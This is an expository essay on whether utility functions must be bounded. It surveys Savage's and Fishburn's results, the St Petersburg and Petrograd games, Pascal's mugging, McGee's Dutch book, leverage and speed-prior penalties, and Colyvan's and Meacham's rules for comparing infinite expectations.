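7. If an act is at least as good as every consequence that a second act could have, it is at least as good as the second act. If it is no better than any of those consequences, it is no better than the second act.

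A horse race illustrates the second axiom. Suppose you prefer a bet that pays $100 if horse B wins to one that pays $100 if horse A wins. If both bets also paid $100 if horse C won, you should still prefer the one that includes B. The sixth axiom excludes consequences that are infinitely better or worse than others, because assigning one to even a very unlikely event could reverse a preference.

Savage used the first six axioms to derive a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, such that the agent ranks acts with finitely many possible consequences by their expected utility. He added the seventh to cover acts with infinitely many possible consequences. He didn't know at the time that the seven together imply that utility is bounded. Fishburn (1970) published the proof in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* and credited Savage with its essentials.

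The proof compares two St Petersburg gambles. Suppose that utility has no upper limit, and let act A pay a utility of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, depending on when a fair coin first lands heads. (The sixth axiom guarantees that there are events that behave like the tosses.) A shortened version of A pays the same if heads comes within n tosses, but only 2 if it comes later. This version has finitely many consequences and an expected utility above n, so it is better than any single consequence worth n or less. By the second and seventh axioms, restoring the later prizes can't make the act worse. Since n can be any number, A is better than every single consequence.

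Let act B be the same as A, except that it pays 4 instead of 2 when the first toss lands heads. By the second and third axioms, B is strictly better than A. But A is better than any single consequence, including every prize B could pay, so by the seventh axiom A is at least as good as B, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the preferences reversed shows that utility also has a lower bound.

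The proof fails if utility is bounded. The expected utilities of the shortened acts then level off, so A is not better than every prize.

The contradiction arises only if A and B are acts that the agent must rank. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the bound on utility to this requirement. Savage counted every assignment of consequences to states as an act, and his states divide into infinitely many events that the agent takes seriously. Without the assumption about acts, utility can be unbounded. An act's value may then include a separate term for its unbounded part, which the paper calls a bubble in preferences, unless a further continuity axiom rules it out.

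### Why defenders say the bound isn't imposed

Defenders of a bounded utility function start from preferences and treat the utility function as only a convenient way to represent them. If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the utility function is bounded without anyone having to choose a limit. It is also natural to think of utility as a quantity that exists before any gamble, such as the number of happy lives in the world, and on that view a bound looks like an arbitrary decision to stop counting.

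The older theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern doesn't require utility to be bounded. It takes probabilities as given and, in its usual form, covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. An agent can satisfy its axioms and have unbounded utilities, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such an agent prefers whichever infinite gamble has the higher expected utility. The St Petersburg gamble and the open-ended form of Pascal's mugging both have infinitely many outcomes. Defenders of bounded utility argue that people who find these cases paradoxical are combining an unbounded utility function with a rule for infinite gambles that no theorem justifies.

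*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises the economist Robert Aumann's argument for bounded utility, which uses only gambles with two outcomes. Suppose you can choose between a long and happy life and a gamble that gives you a small chance of a prize and death otherwise. If your utilities are unbounded, then however small the chance, some prize is good enough to make you take the gamble. Most people would say that no prize is good enough when the chance is small enough. If death has utility 0 and the long life has utility 1, someone who refuses the gamble for every prize at a one-in-a-billion chance must assign no outcome a utility above a billion.

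The paper points out that Aumann's argument leaves another option, which is to treat the long life as infinitely valuable compared with lesser goods. This removes the need for a finite bound but requires giving up continuity. For most purposes, that is probably worse than accepting a bound, because people do risk their lives slightly for small conveniences, as when they drive to a shop.

In *Utility need not be bounded*, Richard Kennaway accepts the theorem about Savage's axioms but argues that the fault lies in the axioms rather than in unbounded utility. He compares the problem to integration. Mathematicians define the integral for simple functions, extend it by taking limits, and accept that some functions, such as sine, have no integral over the whole number line, rather than putting an upper limit on numbers. Kennaway revises Savage's system in the same way, starting with acts that have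 finitely many consequences. His axioms allow unbounded utility, give the St Petersburg gamble an infinite value, and exclude the version whose payoffs alternate in sign.

He also makes the good objection that a bound rules out some games that cause no trouble. One such game pays 1 unit of utility if the first heads comes on the first toss, 2 units if it comes on the second, 3 if it comes on the third, and so on. Its expected utility is only 2, but no agent with a bounded utility function can be offered it.

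One commenter compared Kennaway's revision to a voting system that satisfies every fairness axiom once the elections that would violate them are excluded. People do give some credence to the excluded gambles and have preferences about them. Kennaway replied that every theory leaves something out, and that Savage's leaves out more. Kennaway's axioms also allow a violation of Savage's second axiom. Under them, adding 1 to every prize of the St Petersburg gamble doesn't make it better, because both versions have infinite utility.

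Peter Wakker had already extended Savage's approach to unbounded utilities in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (1993), using a condition called truncation-continuity, which roughly relates the value of an act to the values of versions with their extremes cut off. These alternatives show that coherence in general doesn't require a bound, which comes instead from the demand to rank every conceivable gamble by rules like Savage's. Defenders of a bound can still argue, with some justification, that a complete theory of choice ought to meet that demand.

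### How large the bound is

A common choice of bounded function is

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/c),

where x is, say, the number of lives saved and c is a positive constant. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. For small x the function is almost a straight line, so saving two lives is twice as good as saving one. Once x reaches c, utility is at 63% of its limit, and at 5c it is above 99%. (The formula has no lower limit when x is negative, so losses need a mirror image of it.)

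Saving one life for certain has a utility of about 1/c, and a 10⁻¹² chance of saving unimaginably many lives has an expected utility of about 10⁻¹². If c is 10⁹, the sure life has a thousand times the expected utility of the gamble, but if c is 10¹⁵, the reverse is true. The two are equal when c is about 10¹². In general, a chance p of an unlimited good beats one sure life when p is greater than 1/c.

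This result doesn't depend on the 1 in the formula, because rescaling utility would change the limit and the value of a life by the same factor. A bound is therefore large or small only relative to the value of an ordinary good on the same scale. One life is worth 1/c and the limit is 1, so c is the limit measured in lives.

A bound on utility doesn't have to be tight to stop Pascal's mugging. In *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, an online discussion, one commenter objected that bounds are arbitrary and that the mugging still works if they are wide enough. That is right when the width is measured against ordinary goods, as the case of c = 10¹⁵ shows. But in Bostrom's version, Pascal would give up one happy day for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of the mugger's prize. If his utility for happy days has the form above, he keeps the wallet as long as c is below 10¹⁶ days, or about 27 trillion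 years. Promising more doesn't help the mugger, because the utility of the promise is already close to its limit.

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a recent defence of bounded utility, raised a similar worry. They wrote that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like plain insensitivity to numbers, while an astronomically high one might as well not exist. The following table tests this by showing, for each value of c, whether the sure life beats the 10⁻¹² chance and how much better it is to save eight billion people than to save one billion.

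| c | Sure life compared with the gamble | Eight billion lives compared with one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1,000 times as good | 1.58 times as good |
| 10¹¹ | 10 times as good | 7.73 times as good |
| 10¹⁵ | 1/1,000 as good | 8.00 times as good |

With c at 10¹¹, the agent turns down the gamble and still counts lives almost one for one up to the present population of the Earth. So a bounded utility function can avoid both of the commenter's alternatives, at least for this gamble. Fewer values of c do so if the chance of the unlimited good is greater. At one in a billion, c has to be below 10⁹ for the agent to prefer the sure life, and the first row of the table shows how a c that low affects choices about whole populations.

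The bound also matters if the future could be very large. For an agent with c at 10¹¹, going from a trillion lives saved to any greater number adds at most as much utility as saving the first 4.5 million. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends a bound well above, but not wildly above, its author's hopes for humanity. That would avoid the problem for every future the author thinks realistic. But raising c also lowers the probability at which a promise of unlimited payoff determines the agent's choice.

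### McGee's bets and the reply that utility is "not up for grabs"

The philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utilities will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Such a set is called a Dutch book. Yudkowsky sets out a version in *Trust in Bayes*, with all amounts in units of utility. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands tails, and offers these bets on when that will happen:

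| Bet | Lose | Win | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 3 if on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 if on toss 2 | 9 if on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 3 | 21 if on toss 4 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 22 if on toss 4 | 45 if on toss 5 | 0.03125 |

The series continues in the same way forever. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so an agent who considers them one at a time accepts them all. But if tails first comes up on toss 3, the agent wins 9 units on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. Whichever toss first comes up tails, the agent ends up 1 unit worse off.

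Each prize has to be roughly double the last, so no one can offer the whole series to an agent with bounded utilities. If nothing could make the agent better off by more than 1,000 units, the series stops before the ninth bet, which would need a prize of 1,533 units.

Yudkowsky doesn't accept that this calls for a bound. The first N bets have a positive expected gain for every N, and this gain approaches 0.5 as N grows, but the whole infinite set is worth −1. Since the value of the infinite set isn't the limit of the finite sets' values, he sees no reason why the right decision about it should be the limit of the right decisions about the finite sets. An agent can accept any finite number of bets and stop. If the payoffs are changed so that each bet adds 1 unit of expected gain, the problem is like being told to name any whole number and receive that much money. Every choice is worse than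 some other, but that doesn't make it rational to take nothing.

Neel Krishnaswami, who had sent McGee's paper to Yudkowsky, answered that this gives up too much. He wrote that the reason for choosing by expected utility is that a series of good choices should add up to a good result, and that bounded utilities preserve this. Yudkowsky countered with a puzzle that a bound doesn't solve. Suppose utility can't exceed 1, and someone offers you 0.5 today, 0.75 if you wait until tomorrow, 0.875 if you wait until the day after, and so on. Each delay improves the offer, so an agent who always accepts the delay never gets anything.

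Yudkowsky seems right that McGee's bets alone don't establish a bound, because an agent can judge the infinite set of bets as a single choice and refuse it. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* concedes that nobody has time for infinitely many bets, but quotes McGee's answer that it would be surprising if rationality depended on our having only finitely many choices. McGee's answer is a reason to care about the infinite case, but not a strong reason to resolve it by bounding utility.

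Yudkowsky's broader objection, in a comment elsewhere, was that "the utility function is not up for grabs". On this view, a theory of choice is supposed to help people get what they value, so it should not require them to value something else. As an example, he said there was no finite N for which he would prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. He took this to show that his utility function was unbounded.

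It doesn't quite show that, because an agent with bounded utilities can have exactly the preference he describes. Suppose living for ever is worth 1, and every finite life, however long, is worth less than 0.5. Then the option that includes living for ever is worth at least 0.8, and the other is worth at most about 0.4. A comment under *Trust in Bayes* makes a related point about his remark that he would never decline to have more fun. If utility is 1 − e^(−fun), it is bounded even though more fun is always better.

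Yudkowsky, in reply to Krishnaswami, gave an example that does separate the two views. Once the amounts are large enough, an agent with bounded utilities will prefer a 50% chance of a huge amount of fun to a 49.99% chance of an incomparably greater amount. Yudkowsky finds this "simply stupid". Defenders of the bound accept that his preferences are not open to dispute, but say that his beliefs about his utility function are. Someone who firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could also say that these preferences are not negotiable, but most people would think that person had made a mistake somewhere.

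The comparison with circular preferences is only partly fair, because those cause trouble with three options, whereas Yudkowsky's preferences cause trouble only with infinitely many. But any real agent may be uncertain among infinitely many possibilities, so Yudkowsky can't dismiss the infinite cases as irrelevant to him.

### Small worlds

In the 2008 thread about fanaticism, Carl Shulman showed that a bound can produce strange behaviour. He imagined an agent whose utility is U = 1 − 1/X, where X is the number of cheesecakes that exist. Some physical theories imply that the universe is vast and that X is enormous. If one of them is true, the agent can barely raise its utility, because when X is already 10²⁰, one more cheesecake adds only about 10⁻⁴⁰.

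Now suppose the agent gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the world contains a single cheesecake and that some odd ritual would create another. Under that hypothesis, the ritual would raise the agent's utility from 0 to 0.5, so the ritual's expected value is 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is more than 10³³ times the value of baking a cheesecake in the large world, so the agent will spend its life on the ritual. It now focuses on improbable worlds where hardly anything good exists, rather than on improbable worlds where it can do immense good.

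A commenter called steven replied that not all bounded functions work this way. Suppose that people can make at most a million cheesecakes a year, and that each one counts half as much as one made the year before. Their total value can't exceed 2 million, but a cheesecake made this year always adds 1, no matter how many already exist. The drawback is that the agent cares less about good things merely because they come later. If the universe is also infinite in space, the agent may have to care less about distant things too, and steven wasn't sure how that would work.

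The exponential function avoids part of the problem without any discounting. Suppose B lives have already gone well and the agent can add x more. Utility is then 1 − exp(−B/c) × exp(−x/c), so changing B scales all the differences between options by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* raised what philosophers call the Egyptology objection, that an agent with a bounded utility function might have to find out how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to take a risk today. An agent with the exponential function doesn't have to, provided that its options are the same whatever the number is.

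Shulman's case violates that condition, because the ritual works only if the world is small. If c is 10¹¹ and the large world contains 10¹³ lives, the factor exp(−B/c) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the small-world hypothesis dominates again. If the agent instead counts only the lives it saves itself, as in the earlier examples, its choices depend on how it groups its acts. With c at 10⁹, saving a billion people twice is worth 1.26 if the agent evaluates the rescues separately and 0.86 if it evaluates them together. Shulman's objection therefore applies to bounded functions of the total amount of good, the kind that people who care impartially about everyone are most likely to want.

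### Changing the value of finite gambles

Ord objects that bounding utility changes the values of gambles that were never a problem. The difficulty arose with infinite sums, but a bound also alters choices between gambles with one or two finite outcomes.

With c at 10⁹, saving a billion people for certain has a utility of 0.632. A 63% chance of saving all eight billion has an expected utility of 0.630, so the agent chooses the certain billion. If a lottery decides who belongs to that billion, each person on Earth has a one in eight chance of being saved under the option the agent chooses and a 63% chance under the one it rejects. Everyone would judge themselves better off if the agent chose differently. Philosophers call this a violation of the ex ante Pareto principle, and the commenter who raised the Egyptology objection counted it as another disadvantage of the view.

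Near the lower limit, the agent becomes reckless. Suppose c is 10¹¹ for losses as well as gains, and a coin toss will save one life on heads and destroy ten trillion on tails. The agent would accept a disaster a million times larger on tails in exchange for saving a second life on heads, because the utility of the original disaster is already close to the lower limit.

A defender can make such cases rarer by raising c. With c = 10¹¹, the certain billion is worth far less than the 63% chance of saving everyone. But raising c only moves the distortion to larger numbers, and it makes the agent more willing to gamble on tiny probabilities.

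The other reply is that the bound hasn't changed any values, because none were unbounded before. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* supports this by introspection. When its author tries to imagine an ideal world, each improvement seems to matter less than the last, as though the changes were approaching an optimum. An agent that valued only paperclips wouldn't experience this, since it could always add more and gain as much as before. The author allows that other people's values may be structured differently. A commenter suspected that the feeling merely reflects how quickly people get used to good things, and doubted that suffering has a limit.

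Another commenter predicted that anyone who got close to the bound would care less and less about each new thing and end up "jaded beyond all caring". That doesn't follow, because only ratios of differences in utility affect choices. An agent with the exponential function that is already close to the bound ranks its remaining options exactly as it did at the start, and has as much reason as ever to choose the best of them.

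## The case for unbounded utility with restricted probabilities

An unbounded utility function still gives finite expected utilities if enormous outcomes are improbable enough. Kennaway's example, with prizes of 1, 2, 3 and so on, has an expected utility of only 2. Some people therefore keep utility unbounded and reject the beliefs that make the sum diverge. De Blanc listed this approach among the ways around the 2009 theorem, suggesting that perhaps an agent shouldn't consider every computable environment. The approach needs a theory of choice that doesn't cover every conceivable gamble, and such theories exist. It also needs a reason to think that huge outcomes are improbable enough, which is harder to find.

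### How fast the probabilities must fall

Take a gamble whose utility is never below 1, and let the chance of a utility above N be N⁻ᵃ for some positive number a. Its expected utility is

1 + ∫₁^∞ N⁻ᵃ dN = a/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1,

and infinite otherwise. To see why the dividing line is at 1, group the outcomes into ranges, each covering utilities twice as high as the last. Moving up one range doubles the utilities and multiplies the probability by 2⁻ᵃ. If a is 2, each range adds half as much as the one before, and the sum settles. If a is 1, every range adds the same amount. The St Petersburg gamble lies exactly on this line, since its chance of paying more than 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ.

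| a | Expected utility | Share that comes from utilities above a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.0001% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 25% |
| 1.01 | 101 | 87% |
| 1 | infinite | – |

An agent that knows its probabilities fall at least this fast can bound its error even if its utility is unbounded. Outcomes with utility above N add at most N¹⁻ᵃ × a/(a − 1) to the expected utility. If a is 2, ignoring utilities above a million causes an error of at most 0.000002. If a is 1.1, the agent would have to consider utilities up to about 10³⁰ to guarantee an error below 0.01, so a finite expected utility can still be very hard to estimate.

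The condition applies to beliefs and utilities together. Suppose two agents have the same beliefs, but the second agent's utilities are the squares of the first's. The second agent's value of a is then half as large, so the same beliefs can give the first agent a finite expected utility and the second an infinite one.

### Theories that leave some gambles out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms put few constraints on how an agent values gambles with infinitely many outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, an online post, constructs an agent that satisfies all the axioms but gives such a gamble a value unrelated to its prizes. For example, the agent could value every prize at 0 and the gamble at 1.

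Five years after publishing the proof that Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, Fishburn gave axioms for an agent that ranks only a certain set of gambles (*Unbounded Expected Utility*, 1975). These axioms hold exactly when every gamble in the set has a finite expected utility and the agent ranks them by expected utility. The set can include gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and utility can be unbounded.

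Spinu and Wakker (2012), in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, restate one version of the theorem. Every gamble in the set has an ordinary number as its value, and the value of a mixture of two gambles is the weighted average of theirs. If a gamble is in the set, so is the gamble that remains when the agent learns that the outcome lies in some range, such as "better than y". Two further axioms connect a gamble's value to its outcomes:

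- A gamble is at least as good as y if all its outcomes are, and no better than y if none of them is.
- If a gamble is better than some gamble with finitely many outcomes, it remains at least as good after the agent rules out all outcomes above some high enough level. A matching rule covers bad outcomes.

The first axiom excludes an agent that rates every prize at 0 but a gamble over those prizes at 1. The second excludes an agent that gives a gamble some extra value that disappears if the top outcomes are cut off at any point.

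These conditions rule out the St Petersburg gamble. Suppose it had a value of 10. The first eleven tosses contribute 11, so the later ones would have to contribute −1 in total. But every later prize is worth at least 4,096, so their contribution can't be negative. The same argument applies to any other finite value.

Spinu and Wakker were commenting on a 2011 paper by Freddy Delbaen, Samuel Drapeau and Michael Kupper, which describes the permitted gambles more directly. One of its theorems uses a yardstick for outcomes, such as 1 + x for a prize of x coins, and covers the gambles for which the yardstick's average is finite. Suppose the agent's values for mixtures are weighted averages, as before, and it never prefers a gamble that gives a lower or equal chance of reaching every level of wealth. Then it maximises expected utility, and its utility function can be unbounded but can't grow faster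 than the yardstick. With the yardstick 1 + x, for example, utility can't grow with the square of the number of coins, because some gamble with a finite average payout would then have an infinite expected utility. When the theorem covers all gambles, utility has to be bounded.

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, defended a similar restriction in comments on an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano against unbounded utilities. In Garrabrant's version, an agent that can consider each of a finite number of gambles can also consider any mixture of them. For example, a coin toss between gambles worth 10 and 30 is worth 20. But the agent needn't be able to consider every infinite mixture. A certain prize of 2ⁿ has a finite value for each n, but the mixture that gives these prizes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is the St Petersburg gamble, which has an infinite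 expectation. Garrabrant stressed that the restriction doesn't ban gambles with infinitely many outcomes, many of which have finite expectations.

Learning doesn't take an agent outside such a set. If no utility is negative and the agent sees something to which it gave a probability of one in a thousand, its expected utility can rise at most a thousandfold. So if an agent starts with probabilities proportional to 1/3ⁿ for prizes of 2ⁿ, no observation to which it gave a positive probability can persuade it that the probabilities are 1/2ⁿ. Some defenders of unbounded utility conclude that a theory of choice needn't rank gambles that an agent could never come to believe it faces. This seems a good reply to the demand for a complete theory, provided the agent's starting beliefs are reasonable.

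### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason to think that very large effects are improbable, which Yudkowsky explains in the 2013 blog post *Pascal's Muggle*. Only a few people can each decide the fate of a great many others. Suppose that at most ten people share responsibility for any event, and that at most ten events settle how anyone's life goes. Each person's fate then depends on at most 100 people. In a universe of a trillion people, there are at most 100 trillion links between a person and someone who helps decide that person's fate. Anyone who helps decide the fate of a billion people accounts for a billion links, so at most 100,000 people, or one in ten million, can be in that position.

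In general, a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of being placed to affect N people in this way. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It applies to Pascal's mugger because someone who offers you the chance to save N people is claiming that you are in one of these rare positions. If the mugger promises to save ten times as many people, the promise becomes about a tenth as believable.

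A 1/N penalty isn't enough on its own, because it corresponds to a = 1 in the condition above. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a mugger who offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people, the tower of threes described earlier, for $5. If you give his offer a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3, you expect to save one life. You can then offer a penny to save a five-hundredth as many people, which is 500 times as probable, and again expect to save one life. An agent that considers infinitely many such offers, each with a different N, adds one expected life to the sum for each.

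Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the simplicity prior. Ignoring the factor of 100, a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe and puts N people's fates in your hands gets a probability of at most 2⁻ᴸ/N. If each person counts for at most one unit of utility, its contribution is no larger than

N × 2⁻ᴸ/N = 2⁻ᴸ.

The simplicity weights 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, so the sum converges. In the earlier example of a program that searches for a world with utility above n², the penalty reduces the contribution from 2⁻ᶜ × n to about 2⁻ᶜ/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but the program also needs a few bits to mark where n ends. With the penalty, these bits reduce the terms enough to make the sum converge, which they could not do before.

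De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to the combined prior, even though the prior gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, because the theorem also requires a computable rule that takes a program's number and returns a positive lower bound on its probability. The combined prior has no such rule. In the proof, one of the hypotheses made from programs 0 to x has a utility of size at least B(x), so under the leverage penalty its probability is at most 1/B(x). If 1/q(x) were a computable lower bound on the probabilities of all those hypotheses, q(x) would have to be at least B(x) for every x, and no computable function is. So the agent can't get even a rough probability from a program's length alone. It would first have to know how many people it could affect under that program, and there is no general way to find out.

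Before taking any evidence into account, the agent can still bound the error in the sum. If it has evaluated hypotheses whose simplicity weights add up to m, the remaining hypotheses can change the sum by at most 1 − m. An agent with utilities between 0 and 1 would have the same error bound, and in both cases the bound may never shrink to zero.

The argument assumes a limit to the value of each person affected. That assumption could fail if, for example, someone might live for 3↑↑↑3 years. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson's reasoning also works for points in a network of causes and effects, and a very long life would include many of those. But if a single brief experience could be good without limit, counting people or causes wouldn't make it improbable.

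### Penalties on running time

Another proposal assigns lower probabilities to worlds that take a long time to compute. In *Pascal’s Mugging*, the 2007 post that introduced the problem, Yudkowsky observed that the usual measures of simplicity count a program's length but not the time or memory it needs. A short program can describe a world of 3↑↑↑3 people, but simulating them takes at least 3↑↑↑3 steps.

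The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed such a penalty, but his aim was to make probabilities computable. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber 2003) describes a "speed prior", which assumes that all the data that can't be computed within t steps have a combined probability at most inversely proportional to t. An early version of this assumption appears in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. With the speed prior, a computer can calculate predictions to within any chosen accuracy, which is impossible with the universal prior.

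Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that gives each program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ/t, where L is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it runs. They proved that this variant satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate and still learns well. If some program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, the number of mistaken predictions grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. Computing the prior can take doubly exponential time, so its use is mostly theoretical.

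This weight has the same form as the combined leverage penalty, with running time in place of the number of people. If a world with utility N takes at least N steps to simulate, it again contributes at most 2⁻ᴸ, and the sum converges. Much as before, De Blanc's assumption fails because no general method can compute how long a program will run.

A slightly harsher penalty also gives error bounds on expected utility that shrink to zero, even when utility is unbounded. Let the weight be 2⁻ᴸ/t² and let utility lie between 0 and t. A program that hasn't finished after T steps can contribute at most 2⁻ᴸ/T, so all the unfinished programs together contribute at most 1/T. Only finitely many programs can finish within T steps, because a program can't read more than T of its own bits in that time. An agent that ran them all for a million steps would know the sum to within one millionth, although the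 number of programs makes this impossible in practice. The weights also need rescaling to add up to 1, but the error in their total is smaller still.

This works only if great value takes a long time to compute. Suppose the agent's utility is the number shown on a screen. A short program can write a 1 followed by a thousand zeros in a few thousand steps. The time penalty is a factor of a few thousand, or its square, while the utility is 10¹⁰⁰⁰. With more zeros, the utility grows much faster than the penalty, and the sum diverges again.

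Yudkowsky wrote of the penalty in 2007, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" If worlds that take a lot of computation are improbable, perhaps you should believe that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, or that the universe is a rough simulation of your own mind rather than real quantum physics. Schmidhuber defends the penalty by arguing that if a machine generates our observations, its resources are probably limited. That is possible, but it's a large assumption about a machine nobody has observed. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) calls the speed prior the most conservative of the three priors it compares, because that prior assumes that if there were a faster way to compress the data, someone would already have found it.

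### Evidence that can't overcome the penalty

Hanson's penalty is better argued, but it can be so large that no evidence could outweigh it. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. When you refuse, he tears open the sky and shows you a vast image of himself at a keyboard. You refuse again, because the prior probability of being able to save so many people is about one in a googolplex. Overcoming that prior would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, and your eyes provide perhaps a million bits a second. It would always be more probable that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the whole experience. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons like this "Pascal's Muggle".

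Yudkowsky also gives a less fanciful and more worrying example than the mugger. A physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data exactly. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, unless we destroy ourselves first. Everyone now alive would then have enormous leverage, so the penalty requires the physicist's colleagues to reject the equations however well they fit the data.

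The leverage penalty is much less troublesome on the scale of the observable universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then roughly 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around a room provides far more evidence than that if only early humans have that experience. So the penalty isn't a general reason to dismiss claims that people's actions could affect a very large future.

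Evidence can change your behaviour even when it can't change your belief much. Suppose the mugger claims he will save N lives if you pay him. You give this a prior probability of 1/N, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. The probability rises to about a billion divided by N, so you expect to save about a billion lives by paying. This number depends only on the strength of the evidence, so the mugger can't gain anything by promising more. Yudkowsky thinks this is more sensible than ignoring the evidence, but is uneasy about someone who hands over $5 while remaining practically certain that it will do no good.

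Yudkowsky prefers to reconsider the prior if something happens that it made almost impossible. A reasoner with limited computing power may have misjudged how improbable a hypothesis was, and strong evidence for the hypothesis suggests such a mistake. Merely imagining the evidence isn't a reason to reconsider. A sensible person would react this way, but this isn't yet a rule that keeps expected utilities finite. If seeing the sky open led you to give every such promise at least a one-in-a-million chance, regardless of the number of lives, the sum would diverge again. Yudkowsky called the problem "wide-open" but said he could see no better prior than one with both penalties.

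### The value of whole universes

Christiano objected that the leverage penalty concerns the wrong quantity. Your decision alone may be very unlikely to affect 3↑↑↑3 people. But if a universe can contain that many people, it can also contain that many people in ordinary situations, all deciding whether to eat a sandwich. None of them has unusual leverage, so Hanson's argument gives no reason to think such a universe improbable. If their decisions are correlated with yours, the stakes of your decision are as large as the mugger's.

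This objection is strongest against an agent that follows evidential decision theory and so counts what its choice is evidence for. An agent that counts only what its own act causes can reply that eating the sandwich affects one lunch, however many similar lunches there are. But even this agent can't calculate the expected value of the world as a whole, because the sum over possible universes still includes all the people it doesn't affect. Instead, it has to add up the differences its act makes under each hypothesis. De Blanc's construction makes that method fail under the simplicity prior alone, but the leverage penalty makes the differences small enough to add.

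### Beliefs that the theory excludes

Christiano also doubted that excluding a gamble from the theory addresses the beliefs of people who take the gamble seriously. He said that under his own beliefs, the expected number of happy people diverges, as the expected payoff of the St Petersburg gamble does. A theorem about agents with finite expectations doesn't apply to him unless he changes those beliefs. He thought the restriction made outcomes of very high value impossible even in thought experiments, leaving the agent with no preferences about them.

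Another commenter replied that an agent can think about long St Petersburg games while believing that they are less probable than their short descriptions suggest. This is true of games with a limited number of tosses. A game limited to n tosses has an expected utility of n, so if the agent gives it a probability of 1/2ⁿ for every n, these games add a total of 2 to the agent's expected utility. But to keep its expected utility finite, the agent has to give the unlimited game a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can then raise.

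A defender can answer that nobody could observe the difference. Any finite series of tosses that fits the full game also fits a game with a high enough limit, so the agent's predictions needn't be less accurate. But the agent must be certain that every offer of the full game is false, including one that comes with a proof that the bank can pay.

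## The case for comparing infinite expectations by finer rules

The Petrograd game, which the philosopher Mark Colyvan introduced in 2008, adds one unit of utility to every prize in the St Petersburg gamble. It gives a better prize however the coin lands, but both gambles have infinite expected utility, so expected utility theory treats them as equally good. People who neither bound utility nor exclude such gambles need a rule that ranks the Petrograd game higher. Philosophers have proposed several, which agree about this pair but disagree about others that look almost as simple.

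### Adding up the differences

Colyvan's relative expectation theory subtracts first and adds afterwards. For each possible state of the world, take the utility of one act minus the utility of the other, and multiply by the state's probability. The sum of these products is the relative expectation. For the Petrograd game over the St Petersburg gamble it is

1/2 × (3 − 2) + 1/4 × (5 − 4) + 1/8 × (9 − 8) + … = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

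So the Petrograd game is better by exactly one unit. The method also ranks a St Petersburg gamble with doubled prizes infinitely far above the ordinary one, because the difference between the two is itself a St Petersburg gamble.

These improved games pay more in every state, so a simpler rule would have been enough to rank them. That rule can't rank the Petrogradskij game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. This game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble unless the first heads comes on toss 100, when it pays one unit less. Its relative expectation is 1 − 1/2⁹⁹, and it would be odd to reject it because of that one outcome.

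The method works only if the same coin tosses determine the payoffs of both games. Suppose instead that the Petrograd game uses one coin and the St Petersburg gamble uses another, so that a state is a pair of results. The Petrograd game then pays enormously more in some states and enormously less in others, and the gains and the losses, weighted by probability, each add up to infinity. The relative expectation is therefore undefined, even though each game has the same payoffs and probabilities as before.

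In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham discusses this problem and another that arises when an act changes the probabilities. For example, you can bet either 2 units or 1 unit that a friend's coin will land tails. If you make the larger bet, the friend hears of it and secretly uses a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails. The larger bet has an expected utility of 2/3 and the smaller one has an expected utility of 0, so ordinary expected utility theory ranks the larger bet higher. Colyvan's formula doesn't apply because it multiplies each difference by a single probability, and tails has a different probability under each bet.

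Meacham's solution is to sort each act's outcomes from worst to best and compare the two acts percentile by percentile. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 in the worst half of cases, 4 in the next quarter and 8 in the next eighth, while the Petrograd game pays 3, 5 and 9. The Petrograd game pays 1 more at every percentile, so the total difference is 1, whether or not the games share a coin. For the bets on the friend's coin, sorting gives the correct difference of 2/3.

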